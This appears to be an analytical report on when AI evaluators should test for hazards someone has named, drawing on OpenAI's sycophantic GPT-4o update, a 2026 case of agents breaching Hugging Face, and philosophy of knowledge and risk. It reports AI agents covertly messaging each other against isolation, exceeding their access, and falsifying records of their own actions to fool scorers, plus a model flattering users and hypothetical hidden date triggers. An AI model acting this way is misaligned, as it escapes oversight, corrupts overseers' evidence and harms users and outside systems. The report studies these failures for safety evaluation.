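In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of giving good answers. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

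According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But no evaluation before release specifically tracked it, and nobody had told the staff who tried out the model by hand to look for it. The hazard was mentioned but unlisted, and it seems that nobody screened it either, since OpenAI doesn't describe any decision to leave it out. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes the missing test as a sign that OpenAI released the update too early.

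OpenAI did run automated evaluations of behaviour and a trial of the new version with a small number of users, and both gave good results. The trial was misleading as a test for this hazard, because people tend to like being agreed with, and a more sycophantic model could easily have got a better result. OpenAI had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably contributed to the fault. It adds that each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, and that the changes may have caused the problem in combination.

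Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the figures from the user trial instead, and later described this as the wrong call.

Putting sycophancy on the hazard list might not have stopped the release, even if OpenAI had tested for it. A test would have given the expert testers a figure of their own to set against the trial, and it would have been fairly easy to write. For instance, it could have asked the model to judge a bad business plan and checked whether the verdict changed when the user claimed to have written it. But at the time OpenAI used its evaluations for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch, and it could have treated a sycophancy score the same way. After the episode, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems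 block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or the opinion of testers. Without that promise, the new evaluations would have been much less useful.

In the same account, OpenAI mentioned another hazard, emotional reliance, in which users come to depend on a chatbot for emotional support. Its researchers were already studying this, but in May 2025 their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had therefore gone further than naming the hazard, yet it still required no test for it before releasing a new model. The company said it would treat deeply personal uses of ChatGPT with more care, but it announced a new evaluation only for sycophancy.

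### Messages between isolated agents

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case, because it isn't clear whether anyone had named the hazard beforehand. It happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, each using software tools to pursue a task by itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents are meant to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and evaluation. These agents found a way to leave each other messages, and shared what they learned about getting onto the internet and into other companies' systems.

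Two staff members of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. OpenAI didn't pay them for the work. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), confirms that OpenAI meant the agents to be fully isolated. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

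The published reports don't show whether communication between isolated agents was on OpenAI's hazard list. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the risks its isolation controls were intended to address "included" uncontrolled traffic to the outside, connections to prohibited destinations, and not being able to see or attribute what a model did on the network. Agents leaving messages for each other inside OpenAI's own systems is not among these risks, but the word "included" suggests that the description may be incomplete.

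The stated purpose of the controls doesn't show what OpenAI tested. Somebody at OpenAI must have had a reason for wanting the agents to be separate, so in a loose sense the company had thought of the hazard. OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the isolated environment, but it doesn't say whether these tests checked that one agent couldn't leave a message for another. The reports don't show whether communication between agents was a listed hazard.

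By the time of the attack, however, people at OpenAI had seen it happening:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, staff who were following up a security alert found that agents in an evaluation were using a shared software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.
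- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made the service crash, OpenAI took it offline and began to fix the weaknesses it had found. The leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.
- On 7 July the evaluations resumed, and on 8 July the agents set up a new board. The break-in at Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed the signs or failed to act on them. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine OpenAI's response to the earlier events, so public information about it comes largely from the company itself.

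The observations in May and June were much better grounds for concern than either of the reviewer's notes, because they were evidence that the hazard was real. A rule that evaluators must test for every hazard they hear of wouldn't have helped the leaders who never heard of this one. It might have helped on 27 June, when the people on call knew about the board. They made a decision that resembles screening, but OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Evidently, not everyone who needed to know about the decision heard of it.

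When OpenAI went back through its records, it also found that agents had, in rare cases, already used improvised channels to work together during training. The more serious forms of cooperation, such as sharing data with other agents, had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. OpenAI had these records before July but had not searched them for this behaviour.

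On the second-to-last day of their work, the outside investigators also discovered a hazard they had not expected, which was that agents had been trying to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found some falsification, all of it on a small scale, in about 7% of the records they evaluated. As far as they could tell, the agents were trying to fool the program that scored their tasks, not human readers. But evaluators use the same records to find out what a model did, so a model that can change them weakens the tests for many other hazards.

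Monitoring might have caught the agents even if nobody had listed the hazard. OpenAI had programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little generous, because during the investigation OpenAI improved its monitoring of the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident, which it could do only because it knew what had happened.

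### Hazards that never came true

Hindsight also affects the choice of cases. People know about sycophancy in GPT-4o and the message board because something went wrong and OpenAI then looked back to see who had known what. These cases can't show that untested hazards tend to cause harm, because nobody has counted the named hazards that never did any.

Suppose that people mention 1,000 hazards to a company in a year. The company tests for 100 of them, and three of the other 900 later cause harm. Only one in 300 of the untested hazards caused harm, but a journalist who investigates the three incidents will find that somebody had warned the company every time, and could write a damning article that is entirely accurate. If a test takes two days of work, testing for all 900 would have taken 1,800 days, or 600 days for each harm prevented, even if every test worked perfectly. That would be little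 work to prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but a lot to prevent mildly annoying flattery.

These figures are invented, and the real ones could be much better or much worse. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't give the number of other behaviours its staff had discussed but not tested for. Without that number, nobody can work out how unusual sycophancy was among them.

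Lists of incidents also leave out most faults that a company finds in testing and repairs before release, so the successes of testing get less attention than its failures. Harms that nobody recognises are missing too. Users could see within days that GPT-4o had become sycophantic. If some of them slowly came to rely on it instead of their friends, the change would take much longer to notice, and people could easily attribute it to something else. The lists therefore over-represent hazards that become obvious quickly.

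After a harm has occurred, people can also easily be generous about what counts as having named it. Somebody who once warned that "AI agents may behave in unexpected ways" could claim to have predicted the message board, but that warning would also fit many other events. A detailed account of an incident may make such claims more tempting because it describes one path to harm step by step, and descriptions of that kind made the doctors judge an outcome more likely. Someone who reads the timeline from May to July will probably find the break-in more predictable than it seemed to the staff on call in June. OpenAI partly acknowledges this when it writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

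A single case can still establish that something is possible. The GPT-4o update shows that a rich company can discuss a hazard, publish a rule against it and then release a model without testing for it. The message board shows that direct evidence of a hazard can reach some people in a company without reaching those who decide whether to continue. Both conclusions hold regardless of how many other hazards never materialized. A company can act on both by making sure that warnings reach someone who has to respond to them.

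Measuring how often untested hazards cause harm requires a list of them written before anyone knows the outcome. Screening records would provide that list if companies kept them. After a year or two, an outsider could count how many of the 900 hazards that the company had decided not to test for had caused harm. The company would have to describe each hazard precisely enough for the outsider to tell, and "unexpected behaviour" would be too vague.

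## Does mentioning a possibility make it relevant to what we know?

Before the reviewer's notes arrived, the evaluation team might have said it knew that the chat assistant gave fair recommendations. Nobody had tested for steering, but people know many things they have never tested. After Note A, the same claim sounds rash, although the team has almost the same evidence as before. One theory of knowledge explains this change in a way that seems to support testing for every hazard anyone mentions.

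### Zebras and disguised mules

The philosopher Fred Dretske published the theory's best-known example in 1970. Georgi Gardiner retells it in *The Reasonable and the Relevant* with two fathers at a zoo. Matt points at a striped animal and tells his daughter it is a zebra. He can tell zebras from camels, deer and okapis. He couldn't tell a zebra from a cleverly disguised mule, but most people would say he knows it is a zebra anyway. Tim, the other father, has never heard of okapis, so for all he can see the animal might be one. Since zoos do keep okapis, Tim doesn't know what he is looking at until he reads the sign.

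On a relevant-alternatives theory, to know something a person must be able to rule out the relevant ways of being wrong about it, but may disregard the others. The okapi is a relevant alternative and the disguised mule normally isn't, though that depends partly on what zoos are like. Gardiner notes that such tricks do happen, and if they were common, Matt would have to look more closely.

People rarely rule out a possibility completely. Matt can see that the animal isn't an ordinary okapi, but it could still be an okapi with abnormal colouring and a wig. Gardiner calls a possibility "addressed" once the evidence has eliminated some versions of it and the remaining versions are too remote to matter. Test conversations that show no steering likewise leave open the possibility that the assistant steers very few users, or only those who write in Danish. Whether the team knows that the assistant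 doesn't steer anyone depends on whether the team may disregard those versions.

### Lewis's definition

Lewis (1996) begins *Elusive knowledge* by noting that it sounds contradictory to say someone knows a thing but hasn't eliminated every possibility of error. Yet hardly anyone ever eliminates them all, since there might always be hallucinogens in the tap water. So either people know next to nothing, or they can know things without eliminating every possibility of error, and Lewis calls both conclusions mad.

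He tries to avoid both by defining knowledge so that a person S knows a proposition P if and only if S's evidence eliminates every possibility in which P is false, except those we are properly ignoring. He introduces the exception with a "Psst!", because it works only while nobody draws attention to it. He compares the exception to how people use "every" in a bar. Someone who says that every glass is empty, so it's time for another round, isn't talking about all the glasses in the world.

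For Lewis, S's evidence eliminates a possibility if S's experience and memory would have been different had that possibility been real. An assistant that steered one user in ten would almost certainly have left signs in the team's logs, so clean logs come close to eliminating that possibility. An assistant with the trigger described in Note B would have left the logs exactly as they are, so the team's evidence can't eliminate the possibility of a trigger. Whether the team knows there is no trigger therefore depends entirely on whether it may properly ignore that possibility.

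### Which possibilities may people ignore?

One of Lewis's rules, the Rule of Actuality, is that nobody may properly ignore what is the case. If the assistant does steer users, the team doesn't know otherwise, however careful it has been. The rule stops false beliefs from counting as knowledge, but the team can't use it to choose tests without first finding out whether the assistant steers users.

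The Rule of Belief covers possibilities that S believes, or ought to believe on the evidence, to a high enough degree. The higher the stakes, the lower that degree is. Jurors in a murder trial should take fairly unlikely alternatives seriously, but Lewis thinks they may ignore the possibility that a marvellously well-trained dog fired the shot, unless the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog-trainer. Note A easily falls under this rule, because anyone who understands how a language model uses a conversation ought to take steering seriously. Note B is more like the dog possibility. The stakes are enormous, but the reviewer hasn't given the kind of evidence that the dog-trainer would provide. If the team learned that a disgruntled engineer had tampered with the training data, the rule might well cover Note B too.

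Lewis also lowers the required degree of belief for more specific possibilities. Without this adjustment, a company could divide the worry about hidden triggers into one worry for each day of the next century and dismiss every one as negligible.

Under the Rule of Resemblance, if we may not ignore one possibility, we may not ignore another that saliently resembles it. Lewis uses this to explain why people don't know that they will lose a lottery, however long the odds. One ticket will win, and nobody may ignore that possibility because it is what actually happens. The tickets are all alike, so nobody may ignore the possibility that their own ticket wins either. He also applies the rule to a traveller in a region full of fake barns who happens to look at one of the few real ones. The traveller correctly believes it is a barn, but doesn't know it. If most assistants trained like this one steer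 their users, the team is in much the same position. Its own assistant may be an exception, but the team doesn't know that without checking.

This rule needs a restriction that matters for Note B. An assistant with a perfectly hidden trigger resembles an assistant without one in that the team has the same evidence about both. But a life in which a demon deceives me resembles my real life in the same way, so if this kind of resemblance counted, nobody would know anything. Lewis therefore excludes it, though he admits that the exception looks ad hoc and that he doesn't know how to do without it. The exception is a technicality for zebras but more serious for AI models, because some faults that researchers worry about, such as sandbagging, would leave the evidence looking normal.

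Other rules permit us to ignore things. Under the Rule of Conservatism, we may ignore what the people around us normally ignore, provided that everyone knows they do. Yu and colleagues found few benchmarks that search for unfamiliar hazards, so a team could cite this rule to justify ignoring almost any such hazard. But Lewis says that this permission is very easily defeated, and evidence for a hazard would presumably defeat it. He also permits us to presume that a sample is representative, so the team may assume that its test conversations are like real ones until it has some reason to doubt this.

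So far it makes no difference whether anyone has sent an email, but it does under the Rule of Attention, which Lewis calls more a triviality than a rule. If we are attending to a possibility, however far-fetched, we aren't ignoring it, and so we aren't properly ignoring it. Once the team has read both notes, each describes a relevant alternative, and the team can no longer truly say it knows the assistant has no date trigger.

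The team also loses any knowledge that depended on there being no trigger. In another of Lewis's examples, we know that Bill, who gambles away his spare cash, will never be rich. Then someone mentions that he might win the lottery. We don't know that he won't, so for now we don't know that he will never be rich either. Similarly, a team thinking about Note B can't truly say it knows that the assistant will still behave well in 2041.

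On Lewis's account, a possibility becomes relevant when the people talking attend to it. One odd result is that customers who had never heard of Note B might truly say that the team knows the assistant will behave well in 2041, while the team couldn't truly say so itself. Lewis accepts that people can know less because they are more imaginative. A company could apparently protect its knowledge by hiring reviewers who think of fewer possibilities, or by not reading messages that might raise new ones.

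Lewis distinguishes better knowledge from worse. If he looks round his study and doesn't see Possum the cat, he may know that Possum isn't there while ignoring the possibility that the cat is shut in a desk drawer. If he opens the drawers as well, he knows it better, because he is less likely to lose that knowledge when someone asks about them. Testing for Note A is like opening a drawer. If a journalist asks about steering a year later, a team that has tested for it will have a result to report. On Lewis's theory this is an advantage of testing, but he doesn't claim that anyone has a duty to check every possibility.

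### The butler and the defence lawyer

People can also stop attending to a possibility. Lewis imagines someone who suggests suspecting the butler because she thinks he has a criminal record, but it was the previous butler who had one. Everyone would now prefer to drop the subject, so they talk as if they were ignoring the possibility, and soon they really are ignoring it. If the reviewer said that both notes were meant for another company, the team could drop Note B in the same way. Note A would still be relevant under the Rule of Belief, because steering is plausible whoever thought of it.

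The defence lawyer is a harder case because he and the jurors want different things. He raises a far-fetched possibility, and they wish he hadn't. Lewis says that if they ignored it, they would be bending the rules of cooperative conversation, perhaps for good reason, and that in the meantime there may be no definite answer to whether they know the defendant is guilty. A team is in a similar situation when a reviewer with a financial interest in delaying the release names a hazard.

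In the same passage Lewis remarks that jurors mainly need to decide what to believe, how strongly to believe it, and how to vote. Whether anyone can truly say they know matters less. He likewise thinks the serious business of science is to eliminate possibilities and revise beliefs accordingly. Saying that someone "knows" something is a quick and sloppy way to report which possibilities the person has eliminated. A team that reports how many conversations it ran, and how common the steering would have to be to show up in them, tells readers more than one that says it knows the assistant is fair. Anyone who bases a duty to test on the Rule of Attention therefore relies on the word "know" more than Lewis did.

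### Does a passing mention change anything?

Gardiner, in *Relevance and Risk*, denies that mentioning a possibility makes it relevant, using two cases adapted from Keith DeRose. Loren drives past her bank on a Friday, sees a long queue and decides to come back on Saturday to pay in her wages. Her only evidence that the bank opens on Saturdays is that she saw customers there one Saturday six months ago, but her rent isn't due for two weeks. If somebody in the car says that banks sometimes change their hours, she can still reasonably drive on. Hiram has the same evidence, but he is behind with his rent and may face eviction unless he pays in his wages by Saturday evening. He ought to read the sign on the door whether or not anyone mentions opening hours. But even he doesn't have to address the possibility that an evil demon is deceiving him just because it crosses his mind.

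Gardiner holds that a possibility of error can become relevant because it is a common source of mistakes or because there is evidence for it. If Loren's seemingly competent passengers insist that this branch closes on Saturdays, she has evidence and shouldn't ignore it. An anonymous tip about a school shooting is also evidence, even if it later proves false. So when the reviewer sends a note, it matters whether she is only raising a possibility or vouching that it deserves attention. If she has seen other assistants favour companies named earlier in a chat, Note A also provides evidence. A note about a model misbehaving in 2040 can't have that support, because she can't have observed it.

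Repeating a doubt can blur this distinction. Gardiner describes a husband who keeps hinting that his wife's sister visits only for money. He can do this without lying, by asking her whether anything is missing from her purse. If his wife has some reason to trust him, his hints may eventually amount to evidence, and she then has to deal with suspicions she could once have dismissed. A respected reviewer who sent Note B every Monday might wear down a team in the same way without learning anything new.

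A doubt can also feel relevant when it isn't. Gardiner describes a woman who sues a celebrity for sexual assault. Her therapist confirms that she described the attack ten years ago, before the man was famous. This shows that she didn't make the story up recently, but it also makes people wonder whether she invented it back then because of a lifelong obsession with him. Nobody would have thought of that possibility without the therapist's evidence, and in almost every case it is too outlandish to take seriously.

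The same thing could happen with Note B. Suppose the team thinks there is a nine in a million chance that the assistant has a crude trigger, which reads the date from the prompt, and a one in a million chance that it has a subtle one, which recognises 2040 from the news. The team runs a test with a false date and finds nothing, which rules out the crude trigger. The chance of any trigger has fallen from ten in a million to about one in a million, and the chance of a subtle one has hardly changed. But the team may well be more worried than before, because it is now thinking only about the subtle one.

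Michael Blome-Tillmann keeps much of Lewis's theory but replaces attention with presupposition. People can discuss a possibility while still taking for granted that it is false. A team might read Note B aloud at lunch, laugh, and go on making plans for the 2040s. On Blome-Tillmann's account, the trigger becomes relevant only if they stop taking its absence for granted. That seems closer than Lewis's account to how people treat silly suggestions. But a stubborn team could also read Note A and go on presupposing that its assistant is fair, so the theory still needs something like the Rule of Belief to rule this out.

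Jonathan Vogel disagrees with relevant-alternatives theorists about the zebra, arguing that zoo visitors usually have some evidence against disguised mules. Painting a mule would take a lot of work for little gain, and somebody would probably notice. Matt may therefore know that the animal isn't a disguised mule, and doesn't need permission to ignore the possibility. Evaluators can have similar background evidence. They might find that nobody with access to the training data had a motive to plant a trigger, and note this in the screening record for Note B. But people understand zoos much better than what training does to a language model, so the team should trust such evidence less than Matt trusts his.

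Some philosophers think that whether someone knows something depends partly on what is at stake for him. On this view, Loren may know that the bank will be open while Hiram, who has the same evidence but more at stake, doesn't. Gardiner says that the stakes affect how much evidence someone needs before acting, and leaves open whether they also affect knowledge. Either way, the standard doesn't depend on what is said in the conversation. A team should want more evidence about an assistant that can book and pay for flights than about one that only suggests them, even before the reviewer presses "send".

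### Far-fetched doubts in court

Criminal courts have long faced this problem, because a defence lawyer can always mention one more possibility. In *Hopt v. Utah* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a man's fourth conviction for the same murder, having reversed the first three. His lawyers objected, among other things, to the trial judge's explanation of reasonable doubt. The judge had told the jurors that they had no reasonable doubt if they felt an abiding conviction of guilt, of the kind they would act on in the more important matters of their own lives.

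The U.S. Supreme Court approved the explanation. It observed that "persons of speculative minds" can suggest some other possibility in almost every case, however convincing the proof, and that jurors should not be "led away" by such notions. But the trial judge had also told the jurors to acquit if they could reconcile the evidence with any reasonable hypothesis of innocence. They therefore had to consider whether each possibility the defence suggested was reasonable, which is close to what this report calls screening.

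The philosopher Sarah Moss thinks that proof beyond reasonable doubt requires knowledge, and she uses Lewis's ideas to explain why courts find the standard so hard to define. According to Emad Atiq's review of her work in Jotwell, she argues that a judge who tells jurors not to worry about government conspiracies makes them think about conspiracies, and so risks raising the standard for knowing that the defendant is guilty. The more a judge says about unreasonable doubts, the harder it becomes to convict anyone. Writers of safety reports could have the same problem if they list remote hazards in order to dismiss them, especially as people tend to think a possibility is more likely once someone has spelled it out.

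Courts routinely strike down attempts to define reasonable doubt, as one would expect on Moss's theory, but Atiq suggests another explanation. Perhaps jurors need only enough confidence to make a conviction morally acceptable, given what is at stake. The stakes differ from case to case, so any general definition would mislead. On Moss's view, proof requires knowledge, and nobody can know something false, so nobody has ever proved an innocent person guilty beyond reasonable doubt, however strong the evidence. Atiq's explanation would avoid this awkward consequence.

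Moss also thinks people sometimes ought to attend to a possibility. Under her rule of consideration, someone forming beliefs about a person should often keep in mind that this person might be an exception to a statistical generalisation. For example, a consultant visits an office where most of the women are administrative assistants, sees a woman he has never met and concludes that she is one. If he follows the rule, he will consider that she might have another job. He can't rule this out, so he doesn't know that she is an assistant. Evaluators could adopt a similar rule and keep in mind that a new model might be an exception to its predecessors' good record.

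Gardiner points out that a consultant who breaks the rule never thinks about the woman's other possible jobs. If a possibility is relevant only because someone considers it, this consultant has no relevant alternative to rule out, so he may know what a colleague who follows the rule doesn't. Moss says other factors can explain what is wrong in such cases. Gardiner replies that those factors might equally explain the cases where people follow the rule, which would leave the rule with nothing to explain. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues that Moss's account of legal proof depends crucially on this rule and that we should reject the account. A juror who breaks the rule is presumably a counterexample too.

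Gardiner would keep relevant alternatives in the courtroom but drop the Rule of Attention. She thinks a proof can't stop being a proof when a creative juror thinks of another possibility and become one again when he forgets it. Jurors also attend to the wrong things. Prejudiced jurors may never consider the ways a Black defendant could be innocent, but those possibilities are still relevant. Evaluators make a similar mistake when they overlook a hazard because they don't use the product as its users do.

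She proposes instead that each legal standard has its own fixed boundary. Someone who claims in a civil court that a builder agreed to a contract has to rule out ordinary errors, such as having misunderstood a friendly remark, and a signed document will usually do that. If the agreement mattered in a criminal case, the court would also have to consider whether the claimant forged the signature or conspired with the builder's secretary, so it would need stronger evidence, such as a notary's record of the signing. A company following this model could, for example, require less evidence to release the assistant to a hundred volunteers than to release it to everyone, and neither standard would change when an email arrived.

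Evaluators can learn only so much from juries. Jurors can't go out and collect evidence, so if a reasonable doubt remains they have to acquit. Evaluators often can, so they have less excuse for leaving a doubt unresolved when, as with Note A, they could easily investigate it. A remaining doubt also helps a defendant, whom the law presumes innocent, but counts against a company that is using a safety case. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake* gives a more general reason for caution. It compares much of the philosophical work on legal proof to using studies of intelligence to understand military intelligence. Lawyers and philosophers may mean different things by "evidence" and "reasonable doubt", and a safety report may likewise use "know" in a different sense from philosophers.

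### From "we don't know" to "we must test"

Someone who wanted to base a duty to test on Lewis's theory could argue as follows:

1. If someone mentions a hazard to evaluators, they attend to it.
2. If they attend to a hazard that their evidence doesn't eliminate, they don't know that it is absent.
3. If they don't know that a hazard is absent, they must test for it.

People usually attend to what they are told, at least for a moment. But the person who hears about a hazard may not be the one who decides what to test. OpenAI found, for example, that its on-call staff knew about the agents' message board when its leaders didn't. Attention also fades, so if the duty to test depended on it, a team could escape the duty by forgetting about the hazard.

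The argument that we lose knowledge by attending to a possibility depends on Lewis's Rule of Attention, which Gardiner and Blome-Tillmann reject. I think theirs is the better position for evaluators, because a team needs a standard that doesn't change from day to day. But suppose Lewis is right, and nobody who has just read Note B knows that the assistant has no date trigger.

It still doesn't follow that the team must test for one. Lewis's theory is about when people can truly say that someone knows something, not about what they should do, so the argument needs a further premise, perhaps that nobody should release a system without knowing that it is free of every hazard they are attending to. But then nobody could release anything after reading Note B, because no test the team can run would rule out the trigger. If the team only wanted to be able to say "we know" again, forgetting the email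 would work better than testing.

People often don't know that something bad won't happen, and they respond in many ways other than testing. A homeowner who doesn't know that her house won't burn down this year buys insurance and fits a smoke alarm. Someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know that it will lose, but has no reason to spend a day investigating it. Lewis describes two philosophers who discuss far-fetched possibilities of error while walking through the bush. He says that the part of each mind doing philosophy loses its knowledge of where they are, while the part navigating keeps it. They don't stop to check the map each time they mention a new possibility.

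People can also have a duty to check something they already know. A pilot who watched the ground crew refuel the plane may know that it has been refuelled and still be obliged to look at the gauge. So a lack of knowledge is neither enough to create a duty to test nor always necessary for one.

A more modest premise is that evaluators must test for a hazard if they don't know that it is absent, it is likely or severe enough to matter, and a test would probably reveal it with reasonable resources. This premise is much more plausible, and it distinguishes the two notes, since only the steering in Note A is likely to show up in a test. But whether evaluators must test now depends almost entirely on how likely and severe the hazard is, how good the test is, and what resources it takes. The mention matters mainly because it may be how the team found out about the hazard. If someone on the team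 had thought of the steering on their own, they would have had just as much reason to test for it.

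## When does a named hazard give a reason to test for it?

Merely naming a hazard may add no reason to test for it, but some people who name a hazard also provide evidence for it. In Gardiner's example, police have to follow up an anonymous tip about a school shooting, even if the tip later turns out to be false.

An anonymous tip about a school shooting is evidence because people are much more likely to send one when somebody is planning a shooting than when nobody is. If the school received a hoax every week, another tip would be weaker evidence. Likewise, when someone names a hazard, AI evaluators have evidence for it only if that person was more likely to name it when it was present than when it was absent.

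Suppose that ten in every 1,000 chat assistants steer users as Note A describes, and that the reviewer tries out each assistant before writing about it. She sends Note A for five of the ten that steer users and for 99 of the 990 that don't, because chance runs of recommendations mislead her. Only five of the 104 assistants she warns about steer users, so her note raises the probability of steering from 1% to about 5%. Her warning is still worth having, even though it is wrong about 19 times in 20.

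By contrast, she was equally likely to write Note B whether or not the model had a trigger, so the note doesn't change the probability of a trigger. The team is now considering that possibility, which matters under Lewis's Rule of Attention, but it has learned nothing about the model.

### Arguments from what might happen

Someone could still argue that we should act because the trigger might exist. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this a mere possibility argument, one that draws a conclusion from the bare possibility that an action will have some result. He was writing about nanotechnology. Critics wanted to stop it because it could lead to mind control, and enthusiasts wanted to develop it because it could clear blocked arteries, but nobody knew whether either was feasible.

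Such arguments are sometimes good. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should obviously listen, since he loses nothing by putting the pistol down. Hansson contrasts this with a demand to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ, on the grounds that they might prove toxic after years of use. That demand is much less persuasive, because the devices might also cure people better than existing treatments do. The visitor could also open the pistol and check it in a few seconds, but nobody can check the assistant for a date that way.

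People who are challenged on a mere possibility argument often try to add evidence. Hansson describes a smoker who is told that cigarettes can kill him and answers that newspapers say the same about eggs, meat and milk. The other speaker replies that the dangers of those foods are quite uncertain, while scientists have shown that about half of smokers die prematurely from smoking. The reviewer could similarly strengthen Note A by attaching ten conversations in which the assistant steered her, but she has no evidence to attach to Note B.

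If no evidence is needed, there is no limit to how many of these arguments people can make. Hansson points out that almost any action could cause a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. He warns of two fallacies. One is to reason only from the possibilities that somebody has already put forward. A team makes this mistake if it tests for a trigger in 2040 because that is the year in the email, when 2041 is just as likely. The other is to select possibilities in a biased way, noticing those that support what one already thinks. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson adds that the danger of biased selection is greatest when rich or passionate people have mobilised on only one side. For example, a competitor who wants to delay the assistant will give reasons to worry about it, but probably none to worry about the delay.

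### Hansson's two tests

Hansson proposes two tests for sorting these arguments. In the test of alternative effects, one looks for an opposite result of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. For example, critics warned that armies could attack with insect-sized flying robots. Hansson replies that armies could equally use them to gather intelligence, which might prevent wars if countries that know more about each other fight less. He admits that this assumption is controversial and doesn't claim to have settled the question.

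The test of alternative causes is whether the bad result is just as plausible without the action. Some people objected that nanotechnology would increase inequality between those who have it and those who don't. Any useful technology could do that, including whatever governments might fund instead, so Hansson doesn't count it as a reason to avoid nanotechnology in particular.

Before applying these tests to the reviewer's notes, the team has to decide which action it is judging. Suppose the action is releasing the assistant without testing for the hazard, and the alternative is testing first.

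An assistant that remembers a user's airline might serve her better, for instance because she collects that airline's points. This may be as plausible as harmful steering, so Note A is a poor argument for cancelling the release. It is still a good argument for a test, because the team could find out whether the recommended deals are worse and, if so, remove the bias while keeping the memory. Note A also passes the test of alternative causes, since steering is less likely in an assistant that the team has examined and, if necessary, repaired.

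A hidden date trigger could in principle make the model more careful after 2040 rather than harmful. The reviewer gives no reason to expect one rather than the other, though anyone who plants a trigger is probably more likely to want a harmful one. The test of alternative causes is a stronger objection to Note B, because a false-date test would reveal so little that a harmful trigger would be almost as plausible after the test as before it. Note B therefore fails as an argument for testing, but it could still be an argument for withdrawing the model early.

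If a test would help a company make its chatbot less sycophantic, the company can't justify skipping it by saying that people would otherwise use a rival's chatbot, which may flatter them just as much. At most, that comparison might answer someone who wanted to ban the chatbot.

Both tests depend on judgements of plausibility, which is often what people disagree about when they have little evidence. Hansson calls the tests only a first beginning. By 2011 he had made them the third step in a procedure of five:

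1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Use science to refute some of them or make them more specific.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are, by asking whether they are new, whether they have limits in space and time, and whether they interfere with complex systems.
5. Imagine looking back on the decision later, and choose a course of action that will still be defensible.

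Science can help a lot at the second step. In 1969 people feared that polywater, a supposed form of water, would convert all ordinary water on Earth and kill everything. Hansson recounts that its properties were chemically implausible and that scientists soon showed it didn't exist. Scientists have also found no difference in autism between children who received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and those who didn't, and nobody has suggested a plausible mechanism for a link. They can't prove with absolute certainty that the vaccine never contributes to autism in any child, but Hansson observes that it is equally possible that eating ice cream with strawberries causes autism, or that the vaccine protects against autism.

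A team could take Note B through the last two steps fairly quickly. The hazard would be serious, because by 2040 people may have built the model into systems that nobody fully understands. If the trigger then turned out to be real, a company that had withdrawn the model in 2032 could defend its decision more easily than one that had only run a false-date test, knowing how little the test would reveal.

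### What is a test worth?

Hansson's procedure doesn't tell a team whether a particular test is worth the money. A simple rule is to run a test when

> probability of the hazard × detection power × loss avoided > cost of the test.

The left-hand side is a product because a test is useful only if the hazard is present and the test reveals it. The loss avoided is the harm the company would prevent by repairing the assistant or holding it back. If the company would release the assistant unchanged whatever the result, the loss avoided is zero, so the test has no value.

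These figures are invented. Suppose steering would cost users $200,000 a year for ten years, so finding it would avoid a $2 million loss. After reading Note A, the team thinks there is a 5% chance of steering, and its tests would reveal any steering 80% of the time. For Note B, suppose the chance of a trigger is one in 10,000, a false-date test would reveal it one time in a hundred, and the trigger would do $1 billion of damage. Each test costs $20,000, including staff time, computing power and any delay to the release.

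| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the hazard | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Loss avoided if the team finds it | $2 million | $1 billion |
| Probability × loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Detection power | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Value of the test | $80,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of the test | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The team should test for Note A and not for Note B, but only because the test for Note A is more likely to detect the problem. The expected loss is $100,000 in both cases, so on these figures the trigger is as serious a problem as the steering. If the team skips the test for Note B because it is poor value, and then does nothing else, it has ignored that problem.

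A safeguard can be worth its cost even when a test isn't, because it can work without anyone finding the hazard first. Suppose that withdrawing the model in 2032 costs the company $50,000 and would prevent 90% of the damage from a trigger. The expected benefit is 0.0001 × 0.9 × $1 billion, or $90,000, so the company should plan to withdraw the model, even though it would never learn whether there was a trigger.

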